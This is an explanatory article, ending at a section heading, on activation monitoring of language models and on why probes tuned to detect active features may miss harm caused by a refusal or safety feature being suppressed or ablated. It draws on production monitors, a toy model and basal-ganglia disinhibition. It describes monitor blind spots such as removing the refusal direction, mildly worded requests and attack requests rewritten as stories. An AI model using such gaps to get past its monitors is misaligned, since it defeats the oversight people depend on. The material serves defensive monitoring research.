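# Monitoring for dangerous behavior that works by switching off safety features

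## What internal monitors watch, and what they might miss

Activation monitoring means overseeing a language model by reading the numbers it computes while it works. A developer trains a small classifier on those numbers and runs it alongside the model. The classifier raises an alarm when its output crosses a set threshold. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all use such monitors in 2026. The published ones are designed to detect the presence of something, such as a sign that a user wants help with a cyberattack or that the model is cheating on a task.

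Some harmful behavior could also arise because a safety feature switches off. A chat model refuses dangerous requests because some internal feature suppresses the answer. If that feature switches off, the model answers, possibly without producing any new warning sign. Whether a monitor would detect this depends on which feature switched off and why.

### From activations to an alarm

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a running list of numbers, usually thousands of them, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing text. They hold a great deal of information about what the model is doing, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026)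 point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that nobody can make sense of them by looking at the raw numbers.

A list of a thousand numbers is a point in a space with a thousand dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions, so that the further an activation lies along the line, the more strongly the concept is present. Multiplying each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction and adding up the products measures how far along the line it lies. If the direction tracks harmfulness, the result is a harm reading, meaning how harmful the model's activations represent a request to be. A very harmful request can still produce a low harm reading, and a monitor that relies on the reading could then miss it.

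A feature is a unit of meaning that researchers recover from activations. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary, so that each entry represents something fairly specific. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to predict a layer's output from its input. Most features are at zero on any given text, which is one reason it is awkward to raise an alarm when a feature is inactive.

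A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from activations. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the standard recipe: collect labeled examples, pick a layer, and fit a logistic regression to that layer's activations. For an activation x the probe computes

score = σ(w · x + b)

where w holds one learned weight for each number in x, b is a learned offset, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The monitor compares the score with a threshold. Above the threshold, it raises an alarm, which might block the reply or send the conversation to a more careful reviewer.

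A monitor must combine the thousands of token scores from a long text into one verdict, and the method it uses matters. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested a linear probe that averages over all tokens. It missed 99% of harmful requests buried in very long prompts full of computer code, because a few harmful tokens barely change an average over hundreds of thousands. The design they settled on missed 3% by taking weighted averages inside sliding windows of ten tokens and keeping the highest one.

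In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used a similar approach in training. They smooth the probe's scores over 16 tokens, then weight the training loss toward the tokens scored as most harmful, with almost no weight on those scored as harmless. This is meant to keep the probe from learning to flag the innocent start of a conversation that later turns harmful.

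Both designs are suited to finding a short dangerous passage in a long text, and both lean heavily toward detecting the presence of features rather than their absence. The formula above could use absence as evidence, since a negative weight on a protective feature would raise the score whenever that feature was inactive. But the weights are learned from labeled examples, and in an intact model the features behind refusal are most active on the harmful ones. Training therefore tends to give protective features positive weights, so their inactivity counts as evidence of safety.

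### Measuring a monitor

A monitor's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags, and its recall is the share of harmful inputs it flags. Raising the threshold for flagging lowers both, so a developer has to decide how many missed attacks to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms. In setting their threshold, Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 to a missed attack, and 2 to a false alarm on a legitimate security question.

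The lopsided weights make sense because real attacks are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 requests in a million are harmful. A monitor with perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 1% would raise about 10,100 alarms, of which about 10,000 would be false. Monitors therefore run at false-alarm rates of 1% or well below, and an alarm from a probe usually leads to a second check rather than an immediate refusal.

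Researchers often summarize a monitor's performance with the AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC needs no threshold and is useful for comparing monitors, but it can make a monitor look much better than it is. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, trained a linear probe on the activations of Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, and tested it on 647 indirectly worded harmful requests. The AUROC was 0.91, but with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless chats, the probe flagged 43% of the harmful requests. It flagged 21% of the 340 requests that the model answered at least once in eight tries.

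The discrepancy arises partly because AUROC includes performance at thresholds nobody would use, such as those that flag half of all harmless traffic. A second, safety-specific reason is that the 647 requests include hundreds that the model refuses with or without a monitor, so catching them prevents nothing. Recall on the requests the model would answer is what matters for preventing harm, and a monitor's published AUROC gives little indication of it.

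### Monitors in production

Probes are popular with developers mostly because they take little extra compute. The model has already computed its activations, so the only extra work is the probe's own multiplication and addition. Kramár and colleagues estimate that this takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have a language model read the same prompt, and Cunningham and colleagues' estimates for a probe that reads every layer are similar.

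The Google DeepMind probes are designed to detect users seeking help with cyberattacks. In the study, they classified prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash using one layer from the middle of the model. The findings informed the probes that the company has since deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The study's best arrangement uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and passes the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a language model. This combination made fewer weighted errors than either part alone. Still, when a language model rewrote attack requests as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them.

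Anthropic's system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe draws on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and scores the whole exchange, including the reply as the model writes it. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system as a shadow deployment, scoring live traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. That is roughly 110 escalations per flag, which is workable for a first filter but not for a probe working alone. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system. They found one serious vulnerability but no single method that extracted detailed answers to all eight target questions.

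Pairing a probe with a text classifier works partly because the two make different mistakes. *Activation Monitoring*, an earlier study of simple probes, found no correlation between their errors, and Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between their probe and a classifier than between two classifiers. These results are encouraging, but both monitors might still miss the same requests when the wording is mild enough.

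These systems guard against users. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, a review that compares the Google and Anthropic papers, notes that neither tackles misalignment, where the model itself misbehaves. OpenAI has moved in that direction with the monitoring system described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which targets unauthorized behavior by the company's own agents. Activation probes form the bottom layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally human responders. According to the LessWrong post *Rogue AI Agents Is Surface Level Monitoring Enough*, the probes check every token the model produces. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire also looked for misbehavior by the model. It found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking,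 which is earning a reward by cheating on the task, and built probes that detect it. This is a clear example of the presence-detecting approach, in which developers find a signal that appears during bad behavior and then monitor for it.

Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned toward monitoring partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch less than it used to. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into plain text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The UK's AI Security Institute says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques remain poorly understood.

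*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that enforces only one fixed policy on one particular model and was trained on labels from another language model. How well it works against a model that deliberately evades monitoring is an open question. Even without evasion, the model's own safeguard may never switch on, or may stop working, and the probe might miss this because it detects only what it was trained to detect.

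### Undriven, suppressed, removed

A protective feature is one whose activity suppresses harmful behavior. If its activity is zero while a model writes something dangerous, there are several possible explanations, and the right response depends on which one is correct.

The feature may be undriven, meaning that nothing in the input activates it. This happens in a conversation about gardening, where the feature should be inactive, but it can also happen when the wording of a harmful request doesn't trigger the feature. In both cases, the mechanism is intact.

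The input still drives a suppressed feature, but other active features, called suppressors, push it down at the same time. Because suppressors are active, a monitor that misses the protective feature's inactivity might still detect what is causing it. Turning off the suppressor should reactivate the protective feature on the same input.

A removed feature can no longer have any effect, because someone has edited the weights or is altering the activations as the model runs. Researchers do this in ablation experiments, setting a feature or direction to zero to see what depends on it. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can do the same to cause harm. Rewording the prompt will not bring the feature back, and there may be no active suppressor for a monitor to detect.

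Suppression and removal both produce behavior by silencing whatever was holding it back. This is called disinhibition, a term from neuroscience. It doesn't include a feature that is inactive only because nothing is driving it, since nothing has silenced that feature.

### A toy model

A small invented example shows how these cases look to a monitor. Let h be the harm reading and s the strength of suppression. The protective feature p follows the rule

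p = max(0, h − 1 − s)

so it stays at zero until the harm reading passes 1, then rises with it, and any suppression pushes it back down. The model answers harmfully when

h − 2p > 0

Here h represents both how harmful the request looks and the pull toward giving the harmful answer. A unit of p reduces that pull by twice as much as a unit of h increases it. In real chat models, the best-known candidate for p is the refusal direction, whose removal stops a model from refusing.

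| Case | h | s | p | h − 2p | What the model does | Alarm on h above 2 | Alarm on p above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 | refuses | fires | fires |
| Feature held down | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | answers | fires | silent |
| Feature removed | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | answers | fires | silent |
| Softly worded request | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | answers | silent | silent |

The plain request has a harm reading of 3, which raises the protective feature p to 2 and brings the total to −1, so the model refuses. With suppression at 2, the same request leaves p at exactly zero and the model answers. Removing the feature has the same result, because p is then zero for every request. The softly worded version of the request has a harm reading of only 0.8, which is too low to activate the feature but still enough to get an answer.

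An alarm on h above 2 catches the first three cases and misses the last. Without suppression, the model answers any request with a harm reading between 0 and 2 and refuses everything from 2 upward, so on an undisturbed model the alarm fires only on requests the model was going to refuse. The alarm adds protection only in the held-down and removed cases, where the safeguard has failed and the harm reading has stayed high. A lower threshold, say 0.5, would catch the soft request too, but it would also flag every harmless question that reads as slightly risky. In practice, that could include many questions from security engineers and nurses.

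The alarm on p above 1 does much worse. Of the four cases, it fires only on the plain request, where no harm was coming. It does catch a real failure when suppression is 0.7, because the feature still reaches 1.3 even though the model answers anyway. But this works only for a narrow range of suppression strengths, and the more thoroughly something suppresses the safeguard, the less likely this alarm is to fire.

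An alarm that fires when p is at zero also fails, because almost everything people ask a chatbot leaves p at zero. A useful alarm would need some further sign that p should have been active. The held-down and removed cases provide one, a harm reading of 3. Together with p at zero, that reading shows that something is wrong, but a monitor can't tell suppression from removal from these readings alone, because they are the same in both cases. The soft request has a harm reading of only 0.8, which, with p at zero, could just as easily come from a harmless question on a touchy subject.

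This argument depends on the toy model's assumption that whatever silences the safeguard leaves the harm reading unchanged, which may not hold in real models. If the trick that holds the feature down also makes the model represent the request as milder, the held-down row starts to look like the soft one and the alarm on h stops working. Karne found that softer wording does lower the harm reading in Gemma, so the last row has some basis in a real model. Only experiments can show how often the cases in the other rows occur and whether h stays high when they do.

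## How the brain acts by releasing inhibition, and what recordings miss

For more than forty years, neuroscientists have studied actions that begin when a group of cells stops firing. In the best-understood circuits, they have recorded the cells that stop firing, the cells that silence them, and the movement that follows. They have also switched these cells on and off to see what depends on them.

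No published monitor for language models appears to be based on this work. The closest study of language models, *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026), examines safety features that other features suppress. *Basic syntax from speech* (2023) uses the term disinhibition to explain how a speech-generating network comes to produce several words in one output. Neither proposes a monitor based on the brain, so the comparison is an untested analogy.

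### The brake on eye movements

The eyes move in quick jumps called saccades. The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, triggers them with a burst of spikes, the brief electrical pulses that nerve cells send. In many colliculus cells, the burst rises sharply 15 to 20 milliseconds before the movement, according to *Neural encoding of instantaneous kinematics of eye-head gaze shifts*. Between saccades, cells in the substantia nigra pars reticulata (the nigra) inhibit the colliculus. The nigra is an output structure of the basal ganglia, a set of deep brain structures that help select actions. Nigra cells fire almost continuously, typically 50 to 100 times a second in an awake monkey.

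A saccade toward something desirable can start in the striatum, which receives most of the basal ganglia's input and where most cells fire rarely. When a target excites these cells, they inhibit the nigra cells, which pause and so stop inhibiting the colliculus. The colliculus cells then burst, and the eyes move. Two inhibitory steps in a row have an excitatory result. Okihide Hikosaka and Robert Wurtz established the nigra's role in the 1980s, but direct proof that exciting the striatum releases the colliculus came much later.

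In *Optogenetic manipulation of a value-coding pathway from the primate caudate tail*, Amita, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a virus to make striatal cells in two monkeys sensitive to light, then shone blue light for 20 milliseconds on the endings of those cells inside the nigra. Of the 109 nigra cells they recorded, the light inhibited 66, on average within 5.8 milliseconds, and excited none. A group of 16 colliculus cells became more active for about 200 milliseconds, ten times as long as the light, and over the same period the monkeys made more saccades to the opposite side. The activity probably outlasted the light because colliculus cells excite one another, so a burst continues once it has begun. Someone recording only from the colliculus would have seen excitation, with no sign that a much shorter drop in nigra activity had started it.

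Releasing a cell from inhibition doesn't make it fire unless something is also exciting it. Chevalier and Deniau made this point about the striatum in 1990, and *Cognitive-motor interactions of the basal ganglia in development* likewise says that disinhibition enables a movement without directly causing it. Amita and colleagues relied on this when they let the monkeys watch films during the recordings, which kept the colliculus cells active enough for a change in their inputs to have an effect.

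The substantia nigra can also increase its inhibition of movement. In *Contribution of glutamatergic projections to neurons in the nonhuman primate substantia nigra*, Yoshida and Hikosaka (2025) recorded 129 nigra cells while three monkeys chose between objects that earned a reward and objects that did not. On average the cells fired less for rewarded objects and more for unrewarded ones, and 118 of them changed their firing for both. In another task, the monkeys had to keep their eyes still whatever appeared, and firing rose even for rewarded objects. When the researchers injected drugs that block excitatory input to the nigra, the monkeys looked sooner at objects on the side opposite the injection and broke fixation more often. The drugs weakened the nigra's inhibition of eye movements by reducing the excitation of its cells, without any extra inhibition from the striatum.

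A pause is not always complete, either. *Activity of the Substantia Nigra Pars Reticulata during Saccade Adaptation* (Kojima, Koketsu and May, 2023) studied 58 nigra cells and found that pauses were shallower when saccades started later. The difference lasted from about 40 milliseconds before the saccade began to 15 milliseconds after. An alarm triggered only by complete silence could miss a partial release of inhibition like this.

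### A pause that stops the movement

Recent work in mice suggests that the nigra does more than act as a brake. Ruan and Yin (2026), in *Basal ganglia output dynamically controls skilled forelimb kinematics in real time*, measured nigra activity while mice reached for drops of water and found that it rose during the reach. When the researchers silenced the nigra with light for four seconds, the mice reached less, and stronger light reduced reaching further. Silencing it for only 12.5 milliseconds in the middle of a reach was enough to abort the movement. Raising nigra activity made the movements faster.

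If the nigra only held movements back, silencing it should have helped the mice reach. Ruan and Yin conclude that the nigra's output steers movements while they are under way. Their findings conflict with another recent report that activating the nigra impairs reaching, so the question is still open. Báez‐Cordero, Ortega‐Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Representation of Movement Parameters in Basal Ganglia Output*, recorded 731 nigra cells in rats running on a treadmill and found that some fired more and others less depending on the animal's position and speed. This pattern also fits graded control better than a simple gate.

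These results show that the same brain region can release one movement by going quiet and abort another the same way. Researchers can't tell from the silence alone which will happen, so they have to test the particular circuit and behavior. The findings on saccades still stand, because they rest on direct manipulation in monkeys.

### Omnipause neurons

Omnipause neurons, lower down in the brainstem, also inhibit saccades. They fire steadily while the eyes are still, often more than 100 times a second, and stop for every saccade, whatever its size or direction. *Dissociable Cortical and Subcortical Mechanisms for Mediating the Influences of Visual Cues* describes them as the likely final gate for this reason, and because electrically stimulating them during a saccade interrupts it.

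*Modeling the Triggering of Saccades, Microsaccades, and Saccadic Intrusions* sets out the order of events most clearly, using a computer model. Activity builds up in a group of inhibitory cells until it silences the omnipause neurons completely. This frees the excitatory burst neurons, which drive the cells that move the eye muscles. In the model, the omnipause neurons go quiet because of this inhibition, while their input from the colliculus stays fairly constant.

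Destroying omnipause neurons doesn't set off a large number of saccades, although the neurons look like an ideal protective feature. They are active except during saccades, and stimulating them stops a saccade. According to *Transmitter and ion channel profiles of saccadic omnipause neurons*, experimental damage to them lowers the top speed of saccades but doesn't affect accuracy. *Neuronal control of fixation and fixational eye movements* describes their role in fixation (holding the eyes still) as hypothetical, because there is no direct evidence that inactivating them disturbs it. They might only make the horizontal and vertical parts of a saccade start together.

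Other sources of inhibition, including the substantia nigra, may compensate for the missing one. Whether or not they do, a cell's silence during an action doesn't prove that the cell was preventing it. To show that, researchers also need to remove the cell and see whether the action follows. Removing the refusal direction from chat models does lead them to answer harmful requests, but removing a feature that is merely inactive during harmful answers might not.

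### Disinhibition in the cortex

The cortex has its own version of the circuit, built from three types of cell. Pyramidal cells are the main excitatory neurons. SST interneurons, named after somatostatin, inhibit them. VIP interneurons, named after vasoactive intestinal peptide, inhibit the SST cells. When VIP cells fire, SST cells fire less, and the pyramidal cells respond more strongly to their input.

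Anatomists traced connections of this kind in the hippocampus more than 15 years before anyone showed that they worked as expected. *Interneuron Types and Their Circuits in the Basolateral Amygdala* credits Pi and colleagues with the first functional proof, in 2013. VIP cells make up only 1 to 2% of cortical neurons, as *Hearing in Complex Environments* notes, but activating them in the auditory cortex briefly suppresses SST cells and increases the response of some pyramidal cells to tones. Rewards and punishments strongly activate VIP cells. Some VIP cells also inhibit excitatory neurons directly, but according to *Cortex-wide response mode of VIP-expressing inhibitory neurons by reward and punishment*, the overall effect should still be disinhibition.

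Cortical disinhibition adjusts the strength of neural responses more than it switches them on or off. *A Laminar Organization for Selective Cortico-Cortical Communication* describes a frontal region using a disinhibitory circuit to influence the visual cortex. Cells there responded more strongly to their preferred orientations, while their responses to other orientations stayed the same.

Releasing inhibition can also enable learning. In 2011 Johannes Letzkus and colleagues found that a mild shock to a mouse's foot excites interneurons in the outermost layer of the auditory cortex. These cells inhibit PV interneurons, another class of inhibitory cell, which releases the pyramidal cells below from inhibition. When the researchers prevented this release during training, the mice were much worse at learning to fear a sound paired with the shock. Losing inhibition for a few milliseconds or seconds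 could therefore change behavior long after the inhibition returns, when a recording would show nothing unusual.

### Symptoms of loss and symptoms of release

John Hughlings Jackson, a nineteenth-century English neurologist, distinguished between two kinds of symptoms caused by brain damage, and doctors still use the distinction. A symptom of loss is the disappearance of an ability that needed the damaged part. A symptom of release is new behavior that appears because the damaged part had been holding back healthy tissue elsewhere.

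Muscimol can suppress saccades (rapid eye movements) or release unintended ones, depending on where it is injected. The drug imitates GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, and quiets the cells it reaches. *Eye movement is controlled by basal ganglia-induced GABAergic inhibition* (1989) reports that injecting it into a monkey's superior colliculus made saccades to the opposite side late, small and slow, and eventually stopped them. Injecting it into the substantia nigra caused saccades the monkey did not intend. Injecting bicuculline, which blocks GABA, into the colliculus caused repeated, irrepressible saccades.

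The clinical example closest to this circuit is hemiballismus. A small stroke damages the subthalamic nucleus on one side of the brain, and the patient's opposite arm and leg fling about uncontrollably. The subthalamic nucleus normally excites the nigra and another output station of the basal ganglia. With less excitation, the output cells inhibit the movement centers less. *Neurons under genetic control* includes this standard account of disorders with too much movement but reports that later experiments showed it to be oversimplified. In those experiments, stimulating either of the main pathways through the basal ganglia produced a mixture of excitation and inhibition in the nigra.

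A doctor who looked only for abnormal activity would find it in the healthy movement centers and miss the damaged area, which has gone quiet. A chat model that answers dangerous questions after someone removes its refusal direction has a release symptom in Jackson's sense, because it could already produce the answers.

### Fear that returns after extinction

In a standard fear experiment, a rat hears a tone and then gets a shock. After a few pairings, it freezes when it hears the tone. If the tone then comes repeatedly without the shock, the freezing fades, which researchers call extinction. Two findings suggest that extinction doesn't erase the memory. A rat that learned the fear in one box and underwent extinction in another will often freeze again when it hears the tone in the first box. Fear also returns with time, even if nothing else happens to the rat.

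In an experiment published in 2002, Gregory Quirk trained rats to fear a tone, extinguished the fear and tested them after different delays. Freezing returned gradually and had recovered fully after about ten days, so extinction had not erased the fear memory. When Quirk ran the extinction again, the rats lost their fear faster than they had the first time, so the extinction memory had survived too. The inhibition it provided was still available after ten days, but the tone no longer engaged it well enough to stop the freezing.

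In the same year, Mohammed Milad and Quirk identified cells that seem to form part of this brake by recording from the infralimbic cortex, a region at the front of the rat's brain. The cells did not respond to the tone while the rats were learning the fear or undergoing extinction, but they did the next day, when the rats remembered the extinction. The response was largest in the rats that froze least. Briefly stimulating the region along with the tone reduced freezing even in rats that had never gone through extinction.

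Inhibition can also hide more ordinary memories. *Prediction and memory* describes an experiment in which reducing inhibition in the human cortex brought back traces of learned associations between pictures. Knowledge that a language model seems to have lost through unlearning can also return, but the mechanism may not be the same.

Silence in infralimbic cells, unlike silence in nigra cells, is of little use for monitoring most of the time. It becomes informative when the tone is playing, because the tone is known to trigger these cells in rats that remember extinction. In the toy model, a high harm reading corresponds to the tone.

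### How much a silence reveals

Without a known trigger, the value of a silence depends on how often the cell normally fires. Suppose that a cell produces spikes at random at an average rate of r per second. The chance that it produces none in a window of T seconds is

P(silence) = e^(−rT)

An alarm that goes off whenever the window is empty will have this false-alarm rate. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the window has to last about 4.6/r seconds.

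| Normal firing rate | Chance of no spikes in 50 ms | Window needed for 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per second | 1.8% | 58 ms |
| 10 per second | 61% | 460 ms |
| 1 per second | 95% | 4.6 seconds |

If cells fire randomly, 50 milliseconds of silence is unusual for a nigra cell that fires 80 times a second on average, but normal for a cell that fires once a second. The slower cell's silence would become unusual only long after a saccade had ended. Real nigra cells fire more regularly than this random model assumes, so long gaps are rarer and a pause is stronger evidence.

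An alarm can respond faster if it watches several cells together. If ten such cells fired independently but all tended to pause together, the alarm would need less than 6 milliseconds of joint silence to reach the same false-alarm rate. The gain is smaller in real cells because they share inputs, but a monitor could reasonably watch a group of protective features together.

An alarm on the colliculus burst would be easier to build and, in many cells, would give 15 to 20 milliseconds' warning of the saccade. It would detect the saccade whatever triggered it, but it couldn't distinguish a pause in the nigra from extra excitation. An alarm on striatal firing would detect the striatum suppressing the nigra, but it would miss the muscimol injection, which silences the nigra directly.

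### What recordings miss

Functional MRI, the most common way to study the living human brain, measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the energy that cells use, rather than firing itself. Inhibition also takes energy. *Acute psilocin increased cortical activity in rat* lists three possible causes of a positive signal: direct excitation, a balanced rise in excitation and inhibition that leaves local activity unchanged, and excitation that follows a loss of inhibition. Nikos Logothetis argued in 2008, as *The fuzzy brain* summarizes it, that the oxygen signal alone can't show whether a patch of cortex is mainly excited, mainly inhibited or balanced between the two.

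Recordings in macaques suggest that a bright area on an fMRI scan could be one where inhibition is strong. *Resting fMRI functional connectivity reflects fluctuations in inhibitory interneuron activity* compared the fMRI signal with the firing of single cells at rest. Every cell that the researchers classed as an inhibitory interneuron fired more when the local signal was higher. About half of the excitatory cells also fired more, and the other half fired less.

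Some patterns remain visible in the signal. *Functional MRI reveals subcortical auditory push–pull interactions requiring intercollicular integrity* found opposing responses in the auditory system of rats that closely resemble the excitation and inhibition known from electrical recordings, although it does not claim they are the same. Timing is a harder limit because the blood response takes several seconds to peak, so a 20-millisecond pause in the nigra would not show up separately.

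Electrodes are fast enough, but they are more likely to detect cells that fire. Researchers find a cell by its spikes as they lower an electrode into the brain, so they can pass a silent one without noticing. Kojima and colleagues added to this bias by selecting cells that fired steadily and paused for saccades, and setting aside those with other patterns. That was sensible for their question, but the 58 cells can't show how common such pauses are in the nigra as a whole.

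Summing the activity of many cells can completely hide a pause in some of them. Ruan and Yin first measured a fluorescent signal summed over many nigra cells, which can rise even while some of those cells go quiet. They later imaged single cells as well. A monitor that averages over many features can likewise miss some of them switching off.

Even a perfect record of one cell's spikes can't show why the cell is silent. It may have no excitatory input (undriven), or it may have excitatory input that other cells are cancelling (suppressed). Researchers can separate these cases by recording the currents inside the cell, or by switching off the suspected inhibitory cells to see whether the quiet one starts to fire. Developers can read every activation in a language model exactly, without depending on blood flow or electrode placement, but a feature at zero may also be either undriven or suppressed.

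## Language-model circuits that work by silencing a default

Chat models also produce some of their behavior by disinhibition, including in everyday use. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a famous person, features for the familiar name suppress other features that would have made it decline. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes declining as the model's default and says the model answers when something inhibits that default.

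### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A language model starts as a base model, trained only to continue text. Without its chat format, Haiku continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", a reasonable guess because sentences like this usually end with a sport. Later training teaches the model to act as an assistant and to acknowledge when it lacks the information to answer. In the chat format, its response was an apology that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

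Anthropic's researchers traced this reply with an attribution graph, a diagram that shows which features are active on a prompt and how strongly each one affects the others and the next word. Features about sports promoted naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promoted an apology more strongly. Features that are active on almost any chat prompt directly activate this group, so it is on by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further.

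When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group. This silences some of the group's features and weakens others, and the model outputs "Basketball". The chat format still excites the whole group, so the silent features are off because they are inhibited.

The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they raised the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model made up an answer, and Anthropic reports that it quite consistently said he plays chess. Lowering the same features on the Jordan question sometimes produced hedging words such as "Hypothetical". However, turning on the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity,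 so these features are probably only part of the mechanism.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found related features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Raising an unknown-entity feature made the model refuse almost 100% of the time, even when the question was about a well-known basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. Raising a known-entity feature lowered refusals only slightly, although it caused a hallucination (a made-up answer) in one example. Such features affect whether the model declines in both models, but which ones have the stronger effect differs between the two.

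### A made-up answer

The circuit can also misfire without tampering. The researchers asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name one.

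The known-answer features the researchers had found with the Jordan question were inactive for Batson. For Karpathy, several known-answer and known-entity features were weakly active. When the researchers strongly inhibited these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined to answer. The model probably recognized Karpathy's name but lacked reliable information about his papers, and recognition alone was probably enough to suppress the default.

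A monitor that raised an alarm when the "can't answer" features turned off would have caught this error, but it would also have raised one on most questions the model answers correctly. The known-entity features are easier to read because they are active, but they are active for correct answers too. They were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, which might help, but two prompts can't establish a threshold. A monitor would do better if it also measured whether the model has the particular fact and compared that with the signal that the name is familiar.

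### Models that lean toward answering

Haiku's default may not be typical. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They mixed answerable questions with others that had no definite answer or lacked the necessary information. Just before each model's first word, they computed

margin = (top score of any token that begins an answer) − (top score of any token that begins an "I don't know")

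A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The margin's sign matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

The margin can be split into contributions from individual components, because attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP sublayers, which process each token separately, all add their output to the residual stream. Components that promoted answering were in earlier layers than those that promoted abstaining, which were often too weak to reverse the total. On average, the models were set to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions. Amplifying the answer-promoting components tenfold almost eliminated wrongful abstentions, whereas amplifying the abstention-promoting ones a thousandfold left wrongful answers largely unchanged. Abstaining therefore does not look like a strong default that holds unless something switches it off.

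Both accounts could still be right, because they concern different models and many of the unanswerable questions have nothing to do with unfamiliar names. Adding up the outputs of whole components also can't show whether an abstention signal is weak because little drives it or because something suppresses it. But if the model makes up some answers because its abstention signal was never strong enough, a monitor designed to detect suppression would miss them.

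Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the activations of these components. Its decisions about whether to answer were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than decisions based on the model's own margin, and it wrongly abstained 2.5 times less often. The components held information that was partly lost when the model added their outputs.

### A default "No"

Researchers have mapped another disinhibition circuit in more detail, but in an artificial experiment. Jack Lindsey introduced the setup in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). The researcher adds a vector for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the experiment and traces how the model reaches its answer, mostly in Gemma3-27B, an open Google model with 62 layers.

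To build the vector for bread, the researchers took the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words. They then added four times this vector to the residual stream at layer 37. They told the model in the prompt that half of the trials would contain an injected thought. Across 500 concepts, the model reported an injection in 38.2% of the trials with one and in none of the trials without one. It never reported 63 of the concepts, including silk and mirrors. The perfect false-alarm rate is a little fragile, because it covers only trials numbered 1 to 10, and calling a trial "Trial 30" reliably made the model report apples.

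Without an injection, a group of features in layers 45 to 61, which *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* calls gates, pushes the answer toward "No". The most influential gate is in layer 45, and in ordinary text it is active around emphatic negatives such as "can't say no". An injection activates other features, called evidence carriers, which suppress the gates and allow the model to report that something is there. These carriers are most common in layer 38, just after the injection. There are hundreds of thousands of them, each with only a weak effect. Some are specific to a concept, such as one for geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to interjections.

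The researchers tested the circuit by resetting features to the level they have without an injection, which for the gates means turning them back on.

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Reset up to 200 top gates during an injection | Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1% |
| Copy the gates' activity from injected runs into runs without an injection | The model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials |
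| Reset about 441,000 carriers during an injection | Detection fell from 38.6% to 13.8% |
| Reset the carriers that act on the top gate | The gate's activity roughly doubled |
| Reset the 200 features that most promote "Yes" | No meaningful change in detection |

The last row matters most for monitoring. The features that push toward "Yes" are the obvious ones to watch, but they had no measurable effect on the answer. The model reported an injection largely because the features behind "No" became less active. The gates don't explain everything, though, because copying their activity into clean runs produced fewer reports than a real injection does.

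A monitor that reads the top gate directly might detect some injections that the model denies, although the researchers did not test such a monitor. Carriers suppress the gate even when the injected concept is monuments, which the model never reported, but not strongly enough to change the model's answer.

The default "No" develops in later training. The base version of Gemma3-27B claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The top gate still responds to injections in the base model, but much less, and no single layer stands out when the researchers disable components one at a time. These measurements support a slightly weaker claim than the one in the study's abstract, that the circuit is absent in base models. In OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model with public checkpoints from each stage of training, learning from example answers did not produce reliable detection.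 Reliable detection first appeared after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

### Refusal as a wider brake

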